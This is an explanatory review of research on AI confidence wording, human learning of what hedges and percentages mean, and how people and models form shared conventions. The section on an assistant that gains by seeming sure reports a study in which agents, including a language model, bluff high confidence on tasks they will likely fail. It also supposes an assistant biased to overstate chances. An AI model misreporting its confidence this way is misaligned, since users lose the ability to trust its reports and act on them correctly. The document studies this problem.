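Both methods from 2026 determine the model's confidence before choosing words to express it. In the metacognitive-feedback study, the researchers collected human ratings of many hedges, from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and one other study, and averaged the ratings for each hedge. They then grouped the hedges into ranges of five percentage points. If a sentence has a confidence of 0.72, software randomly draws 20 hedges from the 0.70 to 0.75 range and passes them to an editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the original answer and a description of the intended audience. The editing model chooses from these hedges and adds them to the sentences without changing the facts. This lowered Llama's faithfulness score by 0.02 and left Qwen's unchanged.

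Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite answers after the fact and leave the answering model untouched. They aim at accuracy, with an answer key. Their most reliable starting point is to sample 20 answers, group them by meaning and count the largest group. If 18 of 20 say that the bearing is sound, the starting confidence μ is 0.9. A correction known as Platt scaling then shifts it:

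$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\log\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu}+b\bigr)$$

Here σ is the function that turns any number back into a probability, and the researchers fit w and b to the right and wrong answers in the first 30% of each dataset. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.9, a confidence of 0.9 would become 0.55 and a confidence of 0.6 would become 0.33. For the engineer's bearing, this correction would close the gap between how consistently the model answers and how often it is right.

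Their lexicon relies mostly on ratings by language models. They had models propose hedges, then put each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models, guided by human ratings of some common phrases, each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per hedge. On a separate set of statements, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, so they approximate the average reader's judgment of common phrases fairly well.

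For each hedge, the lexicon stores the spread of the scores as well as their average. The software shortlists 30 hedges with averages near the corrected confidence, picks the five whose spread best matches the spread derived from the 20 sampled answers, and gives them to an editing model. Storing the spread is a good idea because two phrases can both average 50% when readers agree about one and disagree widely about the other, as they do with "possibly". But the spread from the sampled answers doesn't measure disagreement among readers, and it isn't clear why a phrase that divides readers should suit a model whose answers vary.

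On five open models and three benchmarks, the rewriting cut the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% when it started from the sampled answers. When the researchers fitted the correction on one benchmark and applied it to another, the cut was 30% to 62%. The main weakness is that the three models that scored the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers, so a hedge they misread in the same way both times would count as a success. The method also needs 20 samples for every answer it rewrites, whereas a model with metacognitive training writes its number straight away.

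### A fixed vocabulary or free wording?

Yeh and colleagues compared their method, which uses a lexicon of rated phrases, with a version in which the editing model received the target confidence directly and chose its own hedges. The version without the lexicon preserved the content of the answers equally well, but its wording matched the target much less closely. So the lexicon does help, at least when the same models that rated the phrases judge the result.

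Neither method produces a fixed vocabulary like ICD 203's, because the editor still picks among several phrases. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues want that variety, noting that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few expressions and that faithfulness scores don't penalise repetition. Three graduate students compared the team's rewritten answers with those of the hedging-template method on 120 examples. They preferred the rewritten answers about 98% of the time for diversity and naturalness and 95% for helpfulness. The students judged only how the text read, and nobody measured what probability they inferred from it or how they would have acted on it.

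Varied wording makes it harder for regular users to learn how reliable a system's answers are. The engineer needs about 80 cases to learn how often answers with one phrase are correct on one kind of task. If the assistant has 20 phrases for the same confidence, she would need 1,600 cases to learn them separately. She could pool the cases if she knew the phrases meant the same thing, but she can't tell that from the answers. Using one phrase for each step of confidence would be duller but much easier to learn. The steps could also be wider than five points, since the metacognitive-feedback study found no meaningful difference between steps of five and ten.

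A person who asks only one question doesn't benefit from phrasing that stays consistent over time. She needs the phrase that most people interpret correctly in that kind of sentence, and a wide choice of human-rated hedges may serve her well. Hedging customs also differ between languages and professions. Because the rewriting happens after the model produces a numerical confidence estimate, a developer can change the wording for each audience without retraining the model.

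Printing the number would solve much of this. Both systems already have one, but they convert it into a phrase and discard it, even though readers in Budescu's and Wintle's experiments understood a phrase best with its range beside it. The engineer's second pump has an 80% threshold, and 78% and 82% fall on different steps of the five-point map. She is unlikely to notice that difference from two hedges, however carefully people rated them, but she would see it in the numbers, provided the assistant's estimates are precise enough to justify printing them.

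## Can people learn what a system's signals mean by experience?

If an assistant calculates 72% but writes "likely", its users have to work out what the word means. People do this with each other too, and after a few weeks in a job they know which colleague's "should be fine" they can rely on. In the simplest version of the problem, the speaker always uses words the same way and the listener adapts. Researchers have studied this version with human speakers and with simulated AI systems.

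### A cautious speaker and a confident one

In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen (2020) showed people a picture of a girl who wants a blue gumball from a machine too high for her to see into. An adult who can see the mix of blue and orange gumballs tells her "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". The participants could see the mix too, so they knew the chance the adult was describing.

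In the first experiment, 420 people each shared 100 points between two phrases and "something else" to show what they would expect an ordinary speaker to say. They did this for machines with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the right colour. When the phrases were "might" and "probably", the average ratings for the two were similar when about 60% was the right colour. Individuals switched from one word to the other at different points, with one person expecting "probably" only above 75% and another preferring it from just over 50%.

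In the second experiment, 80 new people first watched 20 video clips of one speaker, who was either cautious or confident. In ten of the clips, 60% of the gumballs were the right colour, and the cautious speaker always said "might" while the confident speaker always said "probably". The other clips showed ordinary uses, such as "You'll get a blue one" for a machine with only blue gumballs. Participants then rated what their speaker would say about various machines. At 60%, they expected the word their speaker had used in the clips.

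The cautious speaker had also said "might" more often overall, so listeners could have learned only that this speaker liked the word. Schuster and Degen repeated the experiment with 80 more people and had both speakers use each word ten times. The two groups still differed (t = 2.99, compared with 4.98 in the first version).

In the third experiment, another 80 people watched the same 25 short clips and then inferred the chance from the speaker's words. They heard the speaker say a phrase and spread ten coins over nine machines according to how likely it was that the speaker was looking at each one. People took both "might" and "probably" to mean higher chances when they came from the cautious speaker.

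### Word meanings and habits

A listener can learn what range of probabilities a word covers for a particular speaker, and which words that speaker prefers. Schuster and Degen illustrate the difference with three imaginary speakers, who choose between "might", "probably" and "almost certainly".

| Speaker | "Might" is true above | "Probably" is true above | "Almost certainly" is true above | "Probably" conveys |
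|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60–90% |
| B | 30% | 75% | 95% | 75–95% |
| C | 30% | 75% | 95%, but C avoids the phrase | 75–100% |

If a speaker says "almost certainly" whenever the chance is 90% or more, a listener who hears that speaker say "probably" can infer that the chance is below 90%, even though "probably" is also literally true of a 97% chance. The listener can't reliably infer this from a speaker who rarely says "almost certainly" even when it applies.

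These differences affect what the engineer should do with the pump whose failure loses twenty hours. Opening it takes four hours, so she should do so unless the bearing is at least 80% likely to be sound. If she treats every figure in a range as equally likely, "probably sound" means 75% from A, 85% from B and 87.5% from C. She should therefore open the pump if the message comes from A and leave it running if it comes from B or C.

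Schuster and Degen put this reasoning into a model of the speaker. A speaker who knows that the chance is φ chooses phrase u with a probability proportional to:

$$\exp\bigl(\lambda\,[\log L(\varphi\mid u)-c(u)]\bigr)$$

L measures how precisely the phrase points to φ. If a phrase is true above a threshold θ, L is 1/(1 − θ) when φ is above θ and 0 otherwise, so a phrase with a higher threshold is more informative when it applies. The cost c(u) is high for phrases the speaker avoids. The parameter λ controls how reliably the speaker picks the best phrase, and its estimated value from the first experiment was 2.21.

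Suppose two speakers, B and C, both see a 97% chance. L is 1.4 for "might", 4 for "probably" and 20 for "almost certainly". If no phrase has a cost for B, B says "probably" only 3% of the time. If "almost certainly" has a cost of 3 for C, C says "probably" 87% of the time. A listener who knows these habits can use Bayes' rule to infer the chance from the phrase. In the full model, listeners start out unsure of the thresholds and costs and revise their beliefs after every clip.

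The researchers compared versions of the model in which listeners revise nothing, only the costs, only the thresholds, or both. In all three comparisons, the version that revises both was the most likely to produce the participants' answers, by a factor of at least 10¹¹⁶. The factor is that large partly because the method drew ten artificial responses from every rating, which multiplied the evidence. On a simpler measure, revising thresholds alone explained slightly more variance than revising both in the first version of the second experiment (87% against 82%) and the same amount in the repeat. Revising both explained more in the third experiment (93% against 89%). There is therefore strong evidence that people learn a speaker's word meanings, but weaker evidence that they also learn the speaker's preferences.

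The participants could see the gumballs, so they learned directly from each clip that this speaker would say "probably" for a 60% chance. The engineer sees only whether each bearing lasted or failed, not how likely it was to be sound. If a word means 60%, eight or more of the next ten bearings it describes will still turn out sound about one time in six, and she could easily conclude that it means 80%.

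### Two speakers at once

Each participant in those experiments heard only one speaker, so they may have adapted to the situation in general rather than to that speaker. Schuster and Degen had already tested this in *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* (2019) by showing 104 people both a cautious and a confident speaker, one a man and the other a woman. Listeners expected different words from the two speakers, but the difference was 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.26 when each person heard one speaker.

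A scripting error then produced an unplanned experiment in which both speakers behaved the same way, and the effect grew to 1.68. If listeners had only confused who said what, two identical speakers should have had the same effect as one. The researchers think it likely, though not settled, that people also learn how speakers in general talk in a given setting, and that this pulls their expectations of each individual towards the average.

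Averages also hide large differences between listeners. Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023) reanalysed the 2019 data person by person in *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*. Most people had much the same expectations of both speakers, and only a smaller group had learned how each one used uncertainty expressions.

To find out who learns both, the researchers gave participants four tests of other abilities. Three covered reading experience, resisting a tempting wrong answer and recognising emotions. The fourth, the keep track task, measures how well people update what they are holding in mind. They see a run of words from several categories and then give the last word in each. Among the 67 people with usable scores on every test, only the keep track task predicted how well they told the speakers apart. A preregistered repeat with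 91 people confirmed the link.

Listeners in both of these studies also leaned towards the speaker they had heard last, a pattern that did not appear in the 2019 experiment. Memory therefore seems to matter more than in the earlier explanation. An engineer who reads one assistant's "probably" in the morning and another's in the afternoon may blend the two. With a written log for each assistant, she would not have to rely on memory.

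### A different meaning or a bad estimate?

A speaker who says "probably" about a 60% chance may use the word loosely, or may overestimate the number of blue gumballs in the machine. Listeners would expect "probably" next time under either explanation, so the gumball task can't fully separate the two.

In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* (Cao and Schuster, 2025), a speaker in an airport queue says he will be there "for a bit" or "for a while". A sign beside him gives the waiting time in minutes, so he does not need to estimate it. In a preliminary test with 20 people, the two phrases got similar average ratings for a 30-minute wait. Another 60 people then heard a speaker who always used the same one of these phrases for a 30-minute wait, and they came to expect that phrase from him (t = 3.48). Because he could read the sign, they had presumably learned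 how he used the words. However, the average wait also differed between the two groups, and Cao and Schuster acknowledge that this could have shaped the listeners' expectations.

How far a correction applies depends on why the system's signal was wrong. Suppose an engineer finds that 60% of the bearings an assistant called "very likely sound" were sound. If the assistant uses "very likely" for any estimate of about 60%, she can read the phrase that way for seals and motors too. If it overestimates the life of bearings in particular, the same correction would make her distrust good advice about seals. She can't tell which is true from bearings alone, so she needs some cases from other equipment.

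### Learning to correct a percentage

Many systems show their confidence as a number, and people can also learn to interpret a miscalibrated number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 people for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

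The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was a simulation that was right half the time, and its confidence was the only useful clue. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the AI. The table shows the median confidence each version gave its right and wrong verdicts, and how often people correctly judged whether the verdicts were right.

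| AI version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts at first and 19% by the end, while they accepted 92% of its correct ones. They ended up as accurate as people using the standard version.

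Of the people with the reversed AI, which was less sure when it was right, 44% failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials.

### How the correction forms

Li and Steyvers describe what people learn with two numbers. If c is the confidence that the AI displays and v is the chance that a person gives the AI of being right, then:

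$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\cdot\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logarithm of the odds is zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The equation is a straight line on that scale, so researchers call it a linear-in-log-odds model. The baseline b measures how much a person trusts the AI regardless of the confidence it displays. The slope w measures how much that trust changes with the displayed confidence. Someone whose trust always matches the displayed confidence has b = 0 and w = 1. A negative slope means the person trusts the AI less when it displays more confidence.

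After each trial, the person compares the expectation v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The two numbers then move in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

$$b \leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w \leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. The learning rates α set how far each surprise moves the numbers, and the researchers let them differ between right and wrong verdicts.

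People who saw the overconfident AI started with a baseline of 0.62 and a slope of roughly 0.55, so they read a displayed 60% as 70% and a displayed 90% as 86%. If the AI displays 60% and is wrong, the fitted learning rates for wrong verdicts (0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for the slope) lower the baseline to 0.30 and barely change the slope. People then read 60% as 63% and 90% as 81%. If the AI next displays 90% and is right, the rates for right verdicts (0.29 for the baseline and 0.55 for the slope) raise the slope to 0.76. People then read 60% as 66% and 90% as 88%, a gap of 22 points, compared with 16 at the start.

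By the fiftieth trial, the baseline had fallen to about −1.9 and the slope had risen to about 2.8. For a displayed 60%, log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41, so the log-odds are −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.41, or about −0.76, which means a 32% chance that the AI is right. For a displayed 90%, log(0.9/0.1) is 2.20, so the log-odds are about 4.25 and the chance is 99%. The table compares these readings with how often the simulated AI was right at each level, calculated from the settings the researchers used to generate its confidence.

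| Displayed confidence | Meaning at the start | Meaning after 50 trials | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% | nearly 100% |

People moved in the right direction at 60%, 80% and 90%, but they were still much too trusting at 70%. Suppose the engineer's assistant behaved like this AI and gave a 70% chance that a bearing was sound in the pump whose failure loses ten hours. If she had learned to read that figure as 62%, she would leave the pump running, because 62% is above her 60% threshold. But the true chance that the bearing was sound would be 26%, so she would lose an expected 7.4 hours, compared with the four it takes to open the pump.

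The fitted curve may make people look more trusting than they were. Each person answered only "correct" or "wrong" on each trial, and the model treats someone who answers "correct" 32% of the time as believing the AI has a 32% chance of being right. That person may instead have been sure the AI was wrong and sometimes answered carelessly. The values in the table also come from the averages of b and w, which may not match any individual's.

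The model explains how people could learn so much from 50 cases. The engineer would need about 80 cases to pin down what one word means for one kind of task, and hundreds to learn eleven confidence levels separately. But numbers come in an order, so a wrong answer at 60% also lowers the accuracy she expects at 90%, and she only has to learn a baseline and a slope. Words help her much less, because the order of a language model's hedges varies between subjects.

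The same shortcut makes a reversed signal hard to learn. People begin by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, so their slope has to fall through zero, where the confidence figure seems to mean nothing, before it can turn negative. The learners reached an average slope of −2.15, while the non-learners stopped at 0.01 and ignored the figure. Both groups started with similar slopes, but after a wrong verdict the learners' slopes moved about 30 times as fast. Real reversals are also likely to be fainter than this one. GPT-4o's reversal on school maths was so slight that an operator might never notice it.

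### From the laboratory to the pump room

The simulated AI gave an unusually clear signal. Its settings imply an AUROC above 0.99, so a right verdict almost always had a higher figure than a wrong one. Yona and colleagues report far lower values for language models, and people learn much less from each outcome when the signal is that weak. If answers marked 90% are right only 80% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that ten of them will include at most one error, in which case the AI will look well calibrated in the engineer's record.

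The AI was also wrong on half of its verdicts, which gave people plenty of errors to learn from. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors in 50 answers. That is better for the engineer's pumps, but it gives her very little evidence about which signals go with errors.

Participants had no evidence of their own about the dots, as Li and Steyvers acknowledge, whereas the engineer can listen to the pump and feel whether the casing is hot. If her judgement is good, this should help her gauge whether the assistant is right before the outcome arrives. But it could mislead her if she treats agreement with her own opinion as proof, since she would then trust the assistant less for correcting her. The dot experiment can't show how people combine the two kinds of evidence.

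### When nobody reveals who was right

Feedback in the dot task arrived immediately after every judgement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such feedback. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model before answering again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the earlier conversations, a helpful assistant had always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer.

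People who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes.

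Jones and colleagues varied whether the assistant was right, not how confident it sounded. But a person who can't discover that an assistant is always wrong is unlikely to make the much finer discovery that it is right 60% of the time when it says "probably". However, the participants had little knowledge to check the assistant against, because the researchers had chosen difficult two-option questions, of which an earlier group of students got only 47% right. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which people did adapt to a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. An experienced engineer may know enough about bearings to judge an assistant in this way, though a new apprentice probably doesn't.

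Most workplaces fall between immediate feedback and none, and Li and Steyvers expect delayed feedback to make learning harder. Suppose the engineer gets ten answers a week and learns what happened to the bearings at a shutdown every three months. She will read about 130 answers before she learns any outcomes, interpreting them all as she did at the start. She will then need a record of what the assistant said about each bearing, because she can't learn what "probably" means if she has forgotten which bearings it described. The vendor may also have changed the model in the meantime.

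The engineer never sees some outcomes, and her own decisions determine which ones. If the assistant gives a bearing a 40% chance of lasting, she opens the ten-hour pump and replaces the bearing, so she never learns whether the old one would have lasted. If the assistant is underconfident and such bearings would actually last 70% of the time, leaving the pump running would lose an expected three hours. Opening it takes four, so she loses an average of one hour each time. She can't discover this from her log because it contains no outcomes for those bearings. In the dot task, people learned whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its verdict. To get the same information, the engineer would have to run some of the replaced bearings on a test rig.

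### After a run of confident mistakes

People can also keep acting on what experience taught them after its cause has gone. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence figure. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right and found out immediately. Some saw sensible confidence figures throughout. Others saw sensible figures for the first ten answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then sensible figures for the last 45.

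The five confident mistakes cut the average bet from seven cents to five and the share of correct bets from 89% to 78%. Showing low confidence in correct answers can also do lasting damage. Another group, which saw five right answers with very low confidence instead, reduced its bets less, but its later earnings suffered almost as much, at 4.2 cents per answer compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 with no miscalibration.

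A single confident mistake had no clear effect on bets. People who saw nine went on to earn 118 cents, compared with 207 cents for people who saw none. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones recovered somewhat, from 72% of bets correct soon after the mistakes to 84% in the last 20 answers, but their bets stayed about a cent lower than the other group's.

Participants could not know that the fault was over, so some caution made sense. Still, the learning rule that Li and Steyvers fitted gives most weight to recent cases, so 45 good answers should have largely cancelled the effect of five bad ones. One possible explanation is that people who have just lost money bet less even when they think the AI is probably right. If so, an operator might interpret a signal correctly after a bad week and still hesitate to act on it.

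Telling people that a system is miscalibrated doesn't replace experience with it. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants had support designed to help them notice that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated. The support lowered their average rating of trust in the confidence figures from 4.9 to 4.2 when the AI was overconfident and from 4.9 to 4.3 when it was underconfident, even though the underconfident AI was right more often than its confidence figures indicated. In the dot task, by contrast, people who learned from outcomes raised their baseline trust in the underconfident AI from 0.57 to 2.5. A warning that the figures are off can make people distrust a system in general, while seeing outcomes also shows them which way to correct.

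An employer could provide prompt feedback by having engineers practise on old cases. It would run the current assistant on the readings from 50 past bearings, show the engineer each answer, and then reveal whether the bearing lasted. The cases should include bearings that nobody replaced, so that the engineer sees what happened when the assistant expressed doubt and the pump was left unopened. None of these experiments included such training, and Li and Steyvers didn't test whether what people learned lasted beyond the nine minutes or carried over to another task. An employer that used this training would have to check later, on new cases, whether the engineers still read the figures correctly.

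## Can people and AI systems settle on shared meanings together?

In those experiments, the speakers and simulated assistants kept using words the same way, and only the listener adapted. A real assistant can also change how it uses a word, because its vendor retrains it or because the conversation shapes its wording. If both sides can adjust, they might settle on a meaning that neither chose in advance, as colleagues do.

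### A game with two symbols

David Lewis studied how this could happen with what he called signalling games. Suppose an assistant marks each answer with a circle or a square, and neither symbol means anything yet. The assistant can tell whether its answer is right, which is an idealisation. The engineer sees only the symbol and either accepts the answer or checks it. Both score a point if she accepts a right answer or checks a wrong one, and half the answers are right. In each of these arrangements, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone:

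| Assistant | Engineer | Rounds that score |
|---|---|---|
| Circle when right, square when wrong | Accepts on a circle, checks on a square | 100% |
| Square when right, circle when wrong | Accepts on a square, checks on a circle | 100% |
| Picks a symbol without regard to the answer | Ignores the symbol | 50% |

The uninformative arrangement lasts because the engineer has no reason to look at random symbols, and the assistant gains nothing by choosing symbols carefully if she doesn't look at them.

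A meaning can form without either side reasoning about the other. Suppose the assistant has one jar for right answers and one for wrong answers, each with a circle ball and a square ball inside. The engineer has a jar for circles and a jar for squares, each with an "accept" ball and a "check" ball. In every round, each side draws a ball from the jar that applies, does what it shows and puts it back. If they score, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Five rounds might go like this:

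| Round | Answer | Symbol | Engineer | Point | Chance of a point next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Circle | Accepts | Yes | 51% |
| 2 | Wrong | Circle | Accepts | No | 51% |
| 3 | Wrong | Square | Checks | Yes | 56% |
| 4 | Right | Circle | Accepts | Yes | 59% |
| 5 | Wrong | Square | Checks | Yes | 63% |

Every jar now favours one ball by three to one. The pair scores if both follow the emerging code or both depart from it, so the chance is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. After ten more successes with each symbol, the chance would be 87%. If the first point had come from a square, the pair would have started drifting towards the opposite code.

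Settling on a shared meaning is harder when the assistant is usually right. The engineer scores mainly by accepting, whichever symbol she sees, so "accept" balls pile up in both her jars. Once she has scored four times by accepting on a circle and four times by accepting on a square, she accepts five answers in six regardless of the symbol. Because wrong answers are rare, she is slow to learn that a square could warn her of one.

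### When the assistant gains by seeming sure

Both sides want the same thing in Lewis's game. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when interests differ and the messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning they are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. According to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), messages become less informative as the sender's aims move away from the receiver's, and eventually carry no information.

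Suppose the assistant knows the chance that a bearing is sound, and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally common. It reports whatever figure will lead the engineer to believe the chance is ten points higher than it is, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people accept, and she knows this. She then can't rely on exact percentages. If she took them at face value, the assistant would report 80% for a bearing with a 70% chance of being sound. If she learned to subtract ten points, it would report 90%.

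Two broad words can keep stable meanings even if the assistant wants the engineer to believe a chance 10 points higher than the real one. Suppose "doubtful" covers chances below 30% and "promising" covers the rest. The engineer then believes the midpoint of the range, which is 15% for "doubtful" and 65% for "promising". For a bearing at exactly 30%, the assistant wants her to believe 40%. Both words miss that by 25 points, so it has no reason to shift the border. If the border were at 50%, the words would lead her to believe 25% and 75%. An assistant with a 45% bearing would want her to believe 55%. Since 75% is closer to that than 25% is, it would call the bearing "promising" even though its chance is below the border.

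A ten-point bias allows at most two words. A five-point bias allows three, with borders at about 13% and 47%, and a bias of 25 points or more allows none. The lost detail can waste the engineer's time. She leaves the ten-hour pump running whenever she reads "promising", because 65% is above her 60% threshold. For a bearing at 35%, she loses an expected 6.5 hours, when checking would have taken four.

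Reputation might keep an assistant honest. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent less than her own effort would cost. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, and others report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user can't tell which kind she has, and unless she hands the task over, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

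The fee-seeking agents can't keep reporting honestly in the two-round version. If the user trusted every report of high confidence, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without losing her trust. An agent whose reputation would survive one failure bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, the agent bluffs on every hard task only when today's fee matters enough to it. When hard tasks fail 85% of the time, today's fee must matter more than 85% as much as the next one. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. An agent can also understate its confidence so that the user never sees it fail, but this helps the agent only if she believes that most agents are dishonest.

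The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If both kinds of task are equally common, only 64% of its high-confidence reports are for tasks it would probably complete, while 96% of its low-confidence reports are for tasks it would probably fail. A report of low confidence is therefore still useful, even from a system that benefits from seeming sure.

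The same thing happened with real maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers asked it directly, answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right 87% of the time. Inside the game, they were right 74% of the time. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing the model's reporting habits exactly would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest. The calculations used a formula in place of a real user. The game also gave the model its motive, so the study doesn't measure how often commercial assistants have such a motive.

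### How two people settle on a name

Most experiments on how pairs form conventions use pictures. A speaker describes one picture from a set, a listener tries to pick it out, and the same pictures recur in later rounds. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who begins with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ends with "martini". The shortening takes three to six rounds, and people who didn't hear the long description often can't follow the short one. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a new listener took over after six rounds, and the speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again.

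Hawkins and colleagues explain these patterns with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns at two levels. A person has beliefs Θ about what words mean to people in general and beliefs φₖ about what they mean to each partner k. After a history Dₖ with each of K partners, these beliefs become:

$$P(\Theta,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_K\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\Theta)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\varphi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(D_k\mid\varphi_k)$$

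Experience with one partner changes beliefs about that partner a lot and about everyone else a little, because any one partner may be unusual. Speakers choose phrases by weighing how well each identifies the picture against the effort of saying it, much as in Schuster and Degen's model. At first "martini" could fit several pictures, so a longer description is worth the effort. Each success makes it more likely that this listener connects the word with this picture, so the speaker can drop the rest of the description.

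The model concerns names, but the engineer could treat "probably" the same way. Suppose she expects the word to mean about 70% when an assistant uses it. She thinks this could easily be ten points off for assistants in general, and that any one assistant could differ from the others by another ten. One assistant then says "probably" 21 times and is right 90% of the time. With so few cases, luck could also account for about ten points. These three explanations are equally plausible, so she should attribute a third of the 20-point gap to each. She now expects 83% from this assistant and 77% from one she has never used. If a second assistant had the same record, she would expect 80% from a third assistant.

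Fay and colleagues found a gradual spread of this kind in a 2010 experiment. People in groups of eight played a drawing game with each of the other members in turn. They started afresh with their first few new partners, but with later partners their first drawings were closer to the ones they had settled on before. There were only four groups, so the evidence is thin. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 151 pairs, concludes that a pair's conventions also carry over to figures it hasn't discussed. The engineer needs the meaning of "probably" to carry over in a similar way when she moves from bearings to seals.

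### Language models as partners

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person and a language model can settle on shared meanings in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Each pair saw ten tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes, and played 50 rounds. The partners took turns describing a figure for the other to pick out, and both learned after each round whether the pick was right. The researchers compared pairs of students, students playing with GPT-5, and two copies of GPT-5. They didn't tell the students whether their partner was a person.

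The table shows how the pairs changed over the game. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If "ice skater, leg raised" becomes "ice skater", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description, start to end | Word overlap at the end |
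|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure |

The two copies of the model did badly at first, so they didn't already share names for the figures. They learned, but their messages never got shorter. Jones and colleagues point out that a model has no built-in reason to be brief, whereas every word takes people time and effort.

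Pairs of people used an analogy such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions of the figures. Pairs of GPT-5 did so in 5% and described shapes and angles instead. Speakers reused more of a description if it had succeeded the last time, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Of the people who played with this version, 59% took it for a human. Descriptions in the mixed pairs were as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt. But the mixed pairs remained well behind human pairs on accuracy and word overlap, while two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt did very well. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, not an individual. If so, a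 developer who tests uncertainty wording on a simulated reader may settle on conventions that work between two models but not with people.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that pairs of a person and an AI did badly, even when the partners could talk freely. Over four rounds, the same partner described 12 baskets in order while the other picked them out and could ask questions. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model introduced new words for baskets that the pair had already matched and sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked it to clarify and then gave up.

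In the same study, accuracy between two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%, which seems to contradict the tangram result. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Paige and colleagues, a team with members from both studies, ran 40 more basket games between copies of the same model, and accuracy was high. The new games kept pictures from earlier rounds in the model's context, which the original basket study hadn't done, so the earlier decline may have been a failure of memory. The researchers had also corrected their software, which could explain the improvement instead.

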